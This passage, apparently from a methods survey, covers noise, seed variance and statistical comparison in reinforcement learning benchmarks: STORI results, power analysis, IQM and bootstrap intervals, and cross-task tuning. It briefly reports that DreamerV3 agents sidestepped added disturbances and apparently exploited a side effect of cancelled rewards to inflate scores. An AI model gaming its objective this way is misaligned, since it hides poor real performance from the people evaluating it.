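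| 2.2. Concept drift | $\mathrm{Drift} = \mathcal{D}\big(P_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\Vert\, P_{t+\Delta t}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$ | After 300 steps, the ball is invisible in part of the screen |
| 3.1. Representation | $I(S;O) \approx H(S)$ | The ordinary Atari screen |
| 3.2. Missing state | $I(S;O) \ll H(S)$ | The ball is invisible in part of the screen from the start |

Here $C(\tilde a \mid a)$ is the probability that the game executes $\tilde a$ when the agent chooses $a$, and $\xi$ is a chance event with distribution $F$. $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between the old and new transition probabilities. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the true state, and $I(S;O)$ is how much of it the observation removes. In types 3.1 and 3.2, the game may be deterministic and appear random only because the agent can't tell which state it is in. The paper lists sticky actions as an example of type 1,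 but its formula for their $C$ describes uniform action noise, which the experiments also used.

The researchers modified Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist. They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two algorithms that learn a world model and train largely on episodes that model generates. They trained each algorithm for 100,000 steps per condition with three seeds. The table shows average scores and the published spread. For Boxing, the hidden state is the opponent, which is invisible 70% of the time.

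| Game and algorithm | Ordinary game | Random actions | Random events | Drift | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DreamerV3 | 60.71 ± 41.89 | 8.67 ± 0.30 | 13.80 ± 3.26 | 14.86 ± 1.74 | 10.65 ± 0.41 |
| Breakout, STORM | 24.17 ± 3.55 | 9.20 ± 1.72 | 16.44 ± 2.03 | 20.45 ± 2.92 | 12.05 ± 0.89 |
| Boxing, DreamerV3 | 84.22 ± 1.68 | 39.32 ± 6.79 | 43.00 ± 31.98 | 42.21 ± 35.54 | 56.52 ± 18.45 |
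| Boxing, STORM | 86.18 ± 11.29 | 29.48 ± 15.41 | 54.69 ± 20.44 | 22.44 ± 3.54 | 52.66 ± 25.68 |
| Gopher, DreamerV3 | 3,235 ± 444 | 1,137 ± 57 | 11,334 ± 14,761 | 2,191 ± 407 | 1,521 ± 451 |
| Gopher, STORM | 3,812 ± 2,432 | 1,304 ± 725 | 951 ± 188 | 2,315 ± 893 | 936 ± 107 |
| Bank Heist, DreamerV3 | 562 ± 321 | 198 ± 21 | 664 ± 588 | 683 ± 477 | 850 ± 514 |
| Bank Heist, STORM | 1,016 ± 148 | 128 ± 31 | 468 ± 508 | 268 ± 296 | 43 ± 23 |

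Random actions had the most consistent effect, cutting every average by more than half. For random events in Breakout, the paper's text reports a fall to 15% of the ordinary score, but its results show 23% for DreamerV3 and 68% for STORM. The 15% is closer to DreamerV3's 14% with random actions.

Even the 23% is uncertain, because the ordinary score of 60.71 has a spread of 41.89. If that is the standard deviation over three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from below zero to about 165. STORM's scores vary less, and its loss of 32% on Breakout is easier to interpret. If bricks survive a quarter of all hits, an agent that plays exactly as before loses roughly a quarter of its points, so most of STORM's loss may come from the new rules rather than worse play.

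The researchers also checked whether the world models had learned how random the game was. In a version of Bank Heist that occasionally moves the player to another city, they repeated one action for 1,000 steps. The variance of the real states was higher than in the ordinary game by 299 in DreamerV3's test and 324 in STORM's, but the variance the models predicted rose by only 0.005 and 0.012, respectively. The paper describes this as underestimating variance "by 300×", although 300 is roughly the increase in real variance, not a ratio. The probability of being moved to another city was 0.001 per step, so 1,000 steps contain only one such move on average. The test suggests that the models miss rare jumps, which would matter for an agent that trains in imagination, but it does not measure how well they handle frequent noise.

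In three cases, DreamerV3 avoided the disturbance instead of coping with it:

- In Bank Heist with hidden city blocks, it stayed near the city gates, robbed the banks close by and moved on to the next city, which spared it most of the navigation. It averaged 850 points, while STORM explored the cities and averaged 43.
- In Gopher, the cancelled rewards had a side effect that it apparently exploited, for an average of 11,334.
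- In Boxing with drift, the opponent began to disappear after 300 steps, and one of the three DreamerV3 agents learned to score as much as possible before then.

A high score in a game with added randomness is therefore not enough to show that an agent handles uncertainty well; someone also has to watch how it plays.

### Does robustness to one kind of noise carry over to another?

Robustness to one disturbance carries over to some extent to similar ones. Hausknecht and Stone's second agent had evolved with random actions, and repeated actions barely affected it. But random starts, which put it in unfamiliar positions, lowered its scores a lot. The maze agents coped with late moves and new starting positions but failed in new mazes. Go-Explore and Random Network Distillation also each coped with one kind of noise and did worse with another.

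In the STORI results, which of the two algorithms scored higher also depended on the disturbance. On Boxing, DreamerV3 had the higher average with random actions and STORM had the higher average with random events, though the spreads are too wide to establish either difference. No study here trained the same agents on each type of noise and tested them on all the others, which would answer the question directly. Until someone does, researchers who claim an algorithm is robust should specify which disturbance they tested.

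### More realistic, or only harder?

Noise makes a test more realistic if it resembles conditions where the agent will be used. Sticky actions resemble the slightly irregular timing of a human player or a busy computer. Picking 30% of actions at random has a less obvious real-world counterpart. Rajan and colleagues point out that someone who only wants a high score in a video game may not want any noise, while a robotics engineer may need it to get a policy that works outside the simulator.

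Independent noise is also easier to deal with than many real faults. If each sensor reading has a fresh random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of ten readings of the same quantity has an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32$\sigma$. If the sensor is badly calibrated, all ten readings have the same error, and averaging doesn't help. An agent that copes with independent Gaussian noise may therefore have learned little more than to average its readings.

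If noise makes some failures unavoidable, even a perfect agent loses points, so a lower score doesn't show that a test is more demanding in a useful way. Comparing each agent's score with the best possible score in the noisy version, as the BRIDGE study did for short games, separates this loss from the agent's own mistakes. Where nobody can compute the best possible score, the score of a strong agent trained under the same noise is a rough substitute.

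A benchmark also reflects its designers' assumptions. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends environments developed for other purposes, because researchers who build their own may unintentionally favour certain methods. Atari games meet this condition, but the noise researchers add to them does not. Hausknecht and Stone suggested two-player games, where the other player is a more natural source of unpredictability. For a physical system, an engineer can measure the actual delays and sensor errors, including how long each error lasts, and reproduce them.

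## How much do results differ between training runs, and why?

The HalfCheetah running simulation is deterministic once an episode has begun. In a well-known 2018 experiment, researchers used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train ten agents on it with the same settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. Nagarajan and colleagues consider this perhaps the most shocking result of that study.

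Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of those splits the groups will look significantly different by chance. The experiment showed that five runs can mislead, but measuring how often they do requires training far more agents on each task.

### A hundred runs per task

Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from MuJoCo and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both suites have deterministic dynamics, so noise in the dynamics can't explain any of the variation they found. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes, so a run that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if both agents end up equally good.

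The 100 scores formed a rough bell curve on some tasks, but on others they were skewed or had two separate peaks. Only about 32% of cases passed a normality test, meaning that the test found no significant departure from a normal distribution. About 95% would have passed if all the distributions had been normal.

The clearest example of a two-peaked score distribution was PPO on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed and scored near zero. If, for simplicity, every other run scored $s$, the mean would be $0.7s$ and the standard deviation $0.46s$. The range "mean ± standard deviation" would then be $0.24s$ to $1.16s$, which excludes every failed run. With five seeds, a researcher has a 17% chance of seeing no failures and a 16% chance of seeing three or more, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about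 the same algorithm.

Tanaka and Mahmood also ran TD-MPC, which plans with a learned world model, and its successor TD-MPC2 on the 48 Control Suite tasks. The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum. The range is the difference between the 5th and 95th percentile runs.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run | Range between runs | Range, last 100,000 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
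| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

The medians are averages over all 48 tasks, but the ranges cover only 21. Tanaka and Mahmood left out tasks where the 95th percentile run of at least one algorithm scored below 20% of the maximum, because runs that all fail differ very little. PPO's average range is nearly 300 points on a scale of 1,000, and on walker-stand its runs scored from about 200 to 900. For PPO and SAC, the range was wider at the end of training than over the whole run, so the slower runs had not caught up.

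TD-MPC varied least, but on 17 of the 48 tasks its 95th percentile run stayed below 20% of the maximum. In supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, Tanaka and Mahmood measured ranges of at most 5% over 100 runs. TD-MPC's range was more than twice the largest of these.

Better algorithms are not always more repeatable. On five Atari games with sticky actions, Rainbow's median run scored 56.7% and DQN's 23.2%, yet their ranges were similar, at 14.3% and 17.4%. Rainbow's 5th percentile run (48.8% on average) still beat DQN's 95th percentile run (28.4%). When the gap between two algorithms is this large, a few runs of each would be enough to see it.

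### A real gap with the wrong explanation

A difference in results can pass every check on seeds and still not mean what the researcher thinks. Reveron-Fonseca's audit of October 2026 began with a claim about memory. In a 7-by-7 maze, the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area in front of it and has to pick up a red ball within 32 steps. In a pilot with three seeds, an LSTM (a network that carries information from one step to the next) beat a network without memory by 17 to 42 percentage points.

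The audit used a crossed design. Both kinds of network trained from the same 30 seeds, and every trained agent played the same 64 test mazes, with three replays of each. If an agent's results on a maze change between replays, the cause is luck in its own random choices. If a maze is hard for every agent, the maze is the cause. For the network without memory, the published variances give these shares:

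| Source of variance | One play of one maze | An agent's average over 64 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 1% | 58% |
| Maze | 37% | None, since all agents play the same mazes |
| Mazes that suit some agents better than others | 8% | 5% |
| Luck in a single play | 54% | 37% |

Luck mostly determines the score in a single play, and it still had a meaningful effect on the averages over 64 mazes. When the same saved agents played the mazes again, their first and second scores correlated at only 0.70 (0.81 for the LSTM).

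The LSTM still outperformed the other network, succeeding in 84.0% of test mazes compared with 58.9%. It was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate was 20.8 to 29.5 percentage points.

But the LSTM was also four times larger and could count how many steps had passed. Counting is useful in this task because the reward shrinks with every step and the episode ends after 32 steps. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained more agents, for longer, with 10 or 20 seeds per network, and gave some of them the step number as an extra input. The final test used 64 mazes that no agent had seen.

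| Network | Success without the step number | Success with the step number |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | Not tested |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| No memory, same size as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| No memory, small | 61.9% | 90.7% |

The LSTM led a network of the same size that knew the step number by 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The study plan had required a lead of at least 15 points. Most of the LSTM's apparent memory advantage came from tracking the step number, which accounted for 78% of the full gap between the small network and the LSTM. Size accounted for 9%.

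These results come from one task, one learning algorithm and very small networks, so the share due to the clock will differ elsewhere. In general, though, running more seeds helps establish whether a gap is real but doesn't reveal its cause. Here, thirty seeds made it almost certain that the gap was real.

### Where runs differ less

Differences between seeds can also be small. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) compared four algorithms that learn to reach goals from a fixed collection of recordings. It tested 64 settings of each algorithm on each of four tasks, with five seeds per setting. The average variance in success rate between seeds ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0056, depending on the algorithm and task, which the paper describes as small in all cases.

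Variances of success rates make differences between runs look smaller than they are, because squaring a number below one shrinks it. The variances here correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points, not far below the 8 to 9 points in the maze audit. They are still much too small for runs to have often failed outright. If 30% of runs had failed outright at some setting while the rest succeeded 80% of the time, the variance there would have been about 0.13.

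The fixed recordings probably explain part of this, because every run learned from the same experience. An agent that collects its own data can end up in situations that other agents never encounter. The low variation in supervised learning fits this explanation.

The experimental design also kept the runs similar. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases. After the first phase, all runs in a phase started from the same saved agent, chosen from the best setting of the previous phase. The five seeds in the final phase therefore changed only which recorded moves the network trained on and which goals the program attached to them. Kwok and colleagues found that neural networks are most sensitive to tiny changes at the very start of training, and the shared agent was long past that point.

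The averages also include settings that hardly worked, where all five agents score near zero and so barely differ. For two of the algorithms, results often varied more in the more successful settings. We can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributes. Training from scratch on the same recordings, with every seed allowed to vary, would remove the effect of the shared agent.

### Why some runs fail

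Bjorck and colleagues tested possible causes of failed runs one after another. They studied an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images, using the five Control Suite tasks where its results varied most. On the walker task, most of the 40 runs had similar results, but a handful had learned nothing halfway through training, and most of those never recovered.

Bad luck at the start of training was not the main cause of the variation between runs. For each of five tasks, the researchers made ten pairs of runs that shared only their initial weights and first experiences. If some starts were lucky, the two runs in a pair should have had similar scores, but the correlation was close to zero. Ten pairs would reveal only a strong effect on any single task, but the result was the same on all five. Poor image processing was not the main cause either, because starting with an already trained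 image network barely reduced the variation.

The failed runs had something else in common. The agent's network ends in a function, tanh, that squeezes any number $x$ into the range from −1 to 1. For a motor, the two ends of this range mean full force in opposite directions, and 0 means no force. Learning depends on the slope of this function:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\tanh(x) = 1 - \tanh^2(x)$$

The slope of $\tanh(x)$ is 0.42 at $x = 1$ but only 0.0002 at $x = 5$. When the network outputs large numbers, its actions therefore sit at the extremes and the learning signal almost vanishes. All the runs seem to have begun in this state, and the minority that never left it learned nothing.

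To fix this, the researchers rescaled the features feeding the network's last layer to a fixed length, which prevents very large outputs. On the walker task, this lowered the standard deviation between runs from 350 to 8 and raised the average return from 769 to 957. This is much better evidence of the cause than the pattern in the failed runs, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failures disappeared. Two other common ways to stabilise training, capping the size of each update and raising the learning rate gradually, did not reduce the walker's variation between runs.

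Several such changes together cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than a factor of three, usually with higher returns. High variation is therefore avoidable, at least for this agent.

The same remedy doesn't work for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood added it to PPO and SAC, alone and together with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside every layer. PPO generally improved, with a narrower range or a higher median. SAC's range mostly stayed the same or grew. This may be because SAC already rewards varied actions, which works against extreme outputs. Tanaka and Mahmood kept the settings of the unmodified algorithms, so retuning might have changed the results.

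Luck in early exploration probably matters more when rewards are rare, because an agent that finds a reward early can start learning from it, while another may spend most of its training without any signal. After the first round of fixes by Bjorck and colleagues, four of the five tasks that still varied most between runs had sparse rewards.

### How small differences grow

Bjorck and colleagues found that runs with the same initial weights did not turn out alike. In Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout experiments, however, changing only the initial weights produced the largest relative variation in final scores. Both results make sense if training amplifies small differences of any kind. Changing the weights alone would then be enough to make two runs diverge, and runs with identical weights would still diverge when everything else varies.

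In the runs where only GPU arithmetic varied, the rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to grow large enough to change which actions the agents chose, and the runs diverged from then on. In every group where anything varied, the variance grew as training went on.

A trained policy can also be fragile. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their agents every 250,000 steps, and the score from a given starting position often changed sharply between tests. A slight change in the weights can change one move, and in Breakout one bad move loses the ball. Exactly when training stops is therefore another source of chance variation in the results.

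Reporting each run's best test score instead of its last can increase the variation between runs. When only the choice of stored experiences varied, the standard deviation was 7% of the mean for final scores and 21% for best scores. The figure for best scores was higher because one agent scored above 200 in one test.

Other tasks are less sensitive to changes in the agent's actions. When Bjorck and colleagues replaced a growing share of a successful walking agent's actions with random ones, its return declined gradually. They concluded that an oversensitive environment had not caused their runs to fail.

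### Does environment noise make runs differ more?

One group of agents in the Breakout experiments differed only in the random numbers behind the sticky actions. Relative to the group's mean, their final scores varied more than those of any other group except the one with different initial weights. But their standard deviation in points was 10.9, compared with 47.4 for initial weights, 21.4 for exploration and 15.7 for GPU arithmetic. Sticky-action noise can therefore look like a strong cause of variation when measured relative to the mean and a fairly weak one when measured in points.

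Another limitation is that the experiment shows only that noise by itself is enough to make training runs diverge. Most researchers care more about how much noise matters in ordinary experiments, where the weights and exploration also vary. Noise might add little to the differences these already cause.

The Atari experiments by Machado and colleagues come closer, because they trained ordinary runs of the same algorithms with and without sticky actions. For Sarsa(λ), with 24 runs per game, the standard deviation between runs was lower with sticky actions on all five games, even as a share of the mean. It fell from 21% to 12% of the mean on Asterix and from 12% to 5% on Space Invaders. Those two drops are unlikely to be due to chance under a standard test of equal variances, which assumes normal distributions. The other three are small enough to be due to chance. DQN's standard deviation fell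 on two games and rose on three, but DQN had only five runs per game.

Mild noise may reduce variation between training runs for some algorithms. In a deterministic game, an agent can settle into repeating one path in every episode, and its score depends on whether that path happens to be good. Noise such as sticky actions pushes every agent through many slightly different positions, so its score depends less on luck.

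Rare events could well make results differ more between training runs. If a disaster strikes once in a thousand episodes on average, 37% of runs lasting a thousand episodes will never encounter it. The agents in those runs can't learn to avoid it, but some of the others will.

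## How many runs does a comparison of two algorithms need?

A few runs are enough to rank Rainbow above DQN, but most new algorithms improve on old ones by much less. A *power analysis* estimates how many runs are needed to detect a smaller difference.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose that each algorithm gets $n$ training runs and that scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both. (This is the spread of measured scores, so it includes luck in the test episodes as well as differences between agents.) Each average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

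$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

The significance level $\alpha$ is the probability of reporting a difference when none exists, and researchers usually accept 5%. The probability of missing a true difference of size $\delta$ is $\beta$. The *power* of the comparison is $1-\beta$, and the usual target is 80%.

If the algorithms are equally good, chance alone produces an observed difference of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. This threshold is $z_{\alpha/2}$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. For a true difference $\delta$ to clear the threshold 80% of the time, it has to lie another $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors beyond it:

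$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per algorithm:

$$n = 2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 150 points and a difference of 100, this is 2 × 2.80² × 1.5² ≈ 35.3, so each algorithm needs 36 runs. Halving the difference to 50 points quadruples the requirement to 142. (For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the same formula and gets about 99 runs for a gain of 2 percentage points.)

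With five runs per algorithm, the standard error is 95 points and the power is about 18%. An observed difference has to exceed 186 points, almost twice the true difference, to count as significant. Improvements that reach significance in small studies therefore tend to be exaggerated, even when they are real.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas really help. At 80% power, tests detect 8 of them and flag 4 or 5 of the 90 useless ones, so about 36% of the significant results are false. At 18% power, the figure is 71%. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which the true error rate behind a p-value of 0.05 may be as high as 26%.

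### Estimating the spread in advance

The formula requires $\sigma$ before the study begins, so researchers often run a small pilot to estimate it. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two versions of DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous control, on HalfCheetah as an example. One version explores by adding noise to its actions, and the other by adding noise to its network's weights.

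Five runs of each algorithm gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905. Despite the large gap, Welch's t-test, a significance test that allows for different standard deviations, gave p = 0.1. The power calculation gave a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs and a 19% chance with ten. With ten runs of each, the t-test gave p = 0.0037.

The difference seen in a pilot may be due to chance, so it is safer to set $\delta$ to the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. The pilot's standard deviation is also unreliable. Colas and colleagues found that five runs underestimate the true standard deviation by about 6% on average, and often by much more. In one of their examples, an estimate that was 40% too low reduced the calculated sample size from 17 runs to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives.

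### Skewed and two-peaked scores

The formula also assumes that runs are independent and that the averages roughly follow a bell curve. Averages over many runs come close to a bell curve even when individual scores don't, but averages over only a few runs may not.

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer simulated pairs of equally good algorithms whose scores followed normal, skewed or two-peaked distributions. They counted how often each of six statistical tests falsely detected a difference at the 5% level.

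- Welch's t-test was among the most reliable. Its error rate rose to about 10% in some cases with skewed scores, and more runs didn't fix this. Two-peaked scores pushed it above 5% only with fewer than ten runs.
- The Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of the scores, and textbooks often recommend it for data that are not normal. It did badly when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric, and it got worse as runs were added.
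- The bootstrap test estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the observed runs. It gave far too many false positives with small samples, and Colas and colleagues advise against it below 50 runs.

They recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 1%. Even a suitable test will sometimes indicate a difference where none exists. In their 2018 paper, one comparison of five runs against five gave p = 0.031, although both groups came from the same DDPG program.

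For a given standard deviation, two-peaked scores hardly changed the power of Welch's test, but their standard deviation is large. Suppose 30% of an algorithm's runs fail and score zero, the rest score $s$, and a new version cuts the failures to 10%. Replacing $2\sigma^2$ in the formula with the sum of the two variances gives about 59 runs of each version, even though the new one fails only a third as often.

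Colas and colleagues also compared 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, on HalfCheetah. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. They conclude that 10 to 15 runs would usually reveal a gap of this size, but the formula gives 19. Their table for normally distributed scores shows only 55% power with ten runs, even for a slightly larger gap. Twenty runs would be a safer choice.

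### Why two or three seeds are so uninformative

A standard 95% confidence interval for an average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation estimated from the same $n$ runs. With two runs, $s$ depends on a single gap between two numbers, which may be tiny by luck. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ has to be very large to allow for this.

| Runs | Multiplier $t_{n-1}$ | Interval extends either side by |
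|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 $s$ |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 $s$ |

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on real training runs in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks in which agents must earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. The researchers trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and cost.

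With three seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training and did not show how the methods ranked. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, which a reader could not have known from the three-seed results alone.

Five seeds can be too few, even though the intervals narrowed only slowly after that. If two methods each have an interval of ±22%, the interval for their difference is about ±31%, too wide to detect a 10% improvement. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for most of their experiments, and the intervals still ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest.

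### Comparing algorithms over many games

Researchers usually want one verdict for a whole suite of tasks. To combine Atari games with very different scoring systems, they rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend several ways to summarise the rescaled scores. Take an algorithm X with two runs on each of four games:

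| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9 | 8.5 | 4.7 |

The mean of all eight scores is 1.5, which suggests superhuman play, but it comes mostly from one run on game D. The median of the four game averages is 0.6. It would stay the same if both runs on game A scored zero, or if game D's average were 100.

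The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all the runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. Here it drops 0.0, 0.1, 1.1 and 8.5 and averages 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.575. Like the median, it resists outliers, but it varies less from one set of runs to another because it uses the values of half the scores.

The *stratified bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of such a summary. For each game, a program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats. Drawing separately for each game, which is what "stratified" means, keeps every game's weight the same. One draw might be 0.2 and 0.2 for game A, 0.1 and 0.7 for B, 0.5 and 0.5 for C, and 0.9 and 8.5 for D, which gives an IQM of 0.475. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting IQMs form the interval.

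More redraws don't make up for too few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 redraws but only three runs per game, and redrawing three runs with replacement can give just ten different sets. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs are too narrow, while ten runs on each of 26 games gave good intervals.

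A *performance profile* shows the fraction of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $M$ is the number of games, $N$ the number of runs per game and $x_{m,n}$ the score of one run. In the example, half of the runs score above 0.5 and a quarter score above 1. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, it is better at every threshold. Curves often cross, though. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN, a relative of Rainbow, seems to do better than Rainbow at thresholds above 2 and worse below.

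The *probability of improvement* estimates how often a run of X beats a run of another algorithm, Y, on a randomly chosen game. Suppose Y scores 0.2 and 0.3 on game B. X's run of 0.7 beats both and its run of 0.1 loses to both, so X wins two of the four pairings, or 50%. X's higher mean on game B doesn't raise this figure, because the size of a win doesn't count. A tie counts as half a win, and the final figure is the average over games.

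A value of 60% on this measure means that X wins 60% of pairings, not that X has a 60% chance of being the better algorithm. With enough runs, a researcher could be almost certain of that 60% figure. On Procgen, several published improvements had values between 50% and 70%, so even if the improvements are real, the older algorithm often wins a pairing.

### The Atari 100k study

Agarwal and colleagues tested current practice on Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark with 26 games and only two to three hours of training play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. The researchers trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

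Median scores varied so much that some published figures were far from the algorithm's expected result. The algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to short training, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased in small samples. For SPR, another of the five, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.006 for the IQM.

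In another test, the researchers compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, it took about 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% one. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by up to 20%. Comparisons using the IQM took far fewer runs.

The study also shows that a test with too few runs can miss a real difference. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR's advantage over DER was not significant, but more runs confirmed it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prefer reporting an interval for the size of a difference over a yes-or-no significance test.

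This study does not report that five-run comparisons give false positives more than half the time, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says it does.

### Objections to a single number

The IQM can hide failure because it drops the lowest scores. In the example, it drops the first run on game A, so that run could score far below random play without changing the result. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that anyone who wants an algorithm to work reliably on every task should use a summary that includes the lowest scores, and they use the mean. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below a target score such as 1. For algorithm X it is 0.45, and a worse result on game A would increase it.

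Weighting all games equally can also decide the winner. If a suite contains many similar games, an algorithm that suits them gains an advantage. Jordan and colleagues consider weights derived from a two-player game, which prevent any algorithm from ranking first only because the weights favour it. These weights make the result less precise. With 100 seeds per task, the intervals were 0.183 wide on average, compared with 0.150 for equal weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

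The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the summary statistic, as Agarwal and colleagues found on the full Atari benchmark. A researcher who calculates several statistics can report only the most favorable one. Choosing the main statistic in advance limits this selective reporting, and publishing every run's score lets others calculate the rest.

The sources also disagree about how many runs a bootstrap interval needs. Colas and colleagues say 50, Agarwal and colleagues about 10, and Jordan and colleagues at least 100. They differ partly because they studied different problems. Colas and colleagues compared averages on one task, while Agarwal and colleagues had 260 scores, from ten runs on each of 26 games. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight of their algorithms to be correct at once, and they also had to estimate the scores used for rescaling. Ten runs per game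 is therefore a reasonable minimum for an IQM over a large suite, but not for a claim about one game.

None of these intervals covers games outside the suite. Redrawing the games as well as the runs makes the intervals much wider.

### What more runs cannot fix

Algorithms have settings, called *hyperparameters*, such as the size of each learning step. If researchers tune their own algorithm carefully and leave its rival on default settings, more runs make the result more precise but leave the comparison unfair. On a block-pushing task in CRAX, lowering one setting, the limit on how far PPO changes its policy in an update, raised the reward of three PPO-based methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. They then overtook FOCOPS, a rival method.

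Reporting only the best results is just as misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) notes that it was not uncommon for papers to report only their top few runs. Others report the best checkpoint, which is the one with the highest test score during training. If an agent's test scores fluctuate independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of 50, the best of ten will on average be about 77 points above that level.

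This happened on Atari 100k. CURL appeared to beat DER, but its published score was the best of ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result. Another method, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings for each game. Taking the best of eight DER results for each game, with a dummy setting that changed nothing, reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

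One could defend picking the best run by saying that users would do the same. If so, the algorithm under test is "train five agents and keep the best", and each sample of its performance requires five training runs. The other algorithm should get the same best-of-five selection.

Running many tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each uses a level of 0.5%, and the worked example needs 60 runs per algorithm instead of 36.

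### Tuning once for all tasks

Tuning with few runs can also produce the wrong ranking by selecting settings that did well by chance. In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small tasks to establish the correct order. They then simulated 10,000 papers, tuning the algorithms separately on each task with fewer runs. The table shows how often the order in these simulated papers was wrong.

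| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Their alternative uses one setting for all tasks:

1. Try every setting on every task with a few runs, for example three.
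2. Put the scores from different tasks on a common scale.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the best average over all tasks.
4. Run that setting again many more times, for example 100 times per task, and report those results.

Averaging over tasks makes the choice less sensitive to luck, and the new runs in step 4 remove the bias that comes from picking the setting with the best score. With 50 settings and six tasks, the procedure takes 900 runs for tuning and 600 for the final test, while running every setting 100 times on each task would take 30,000.

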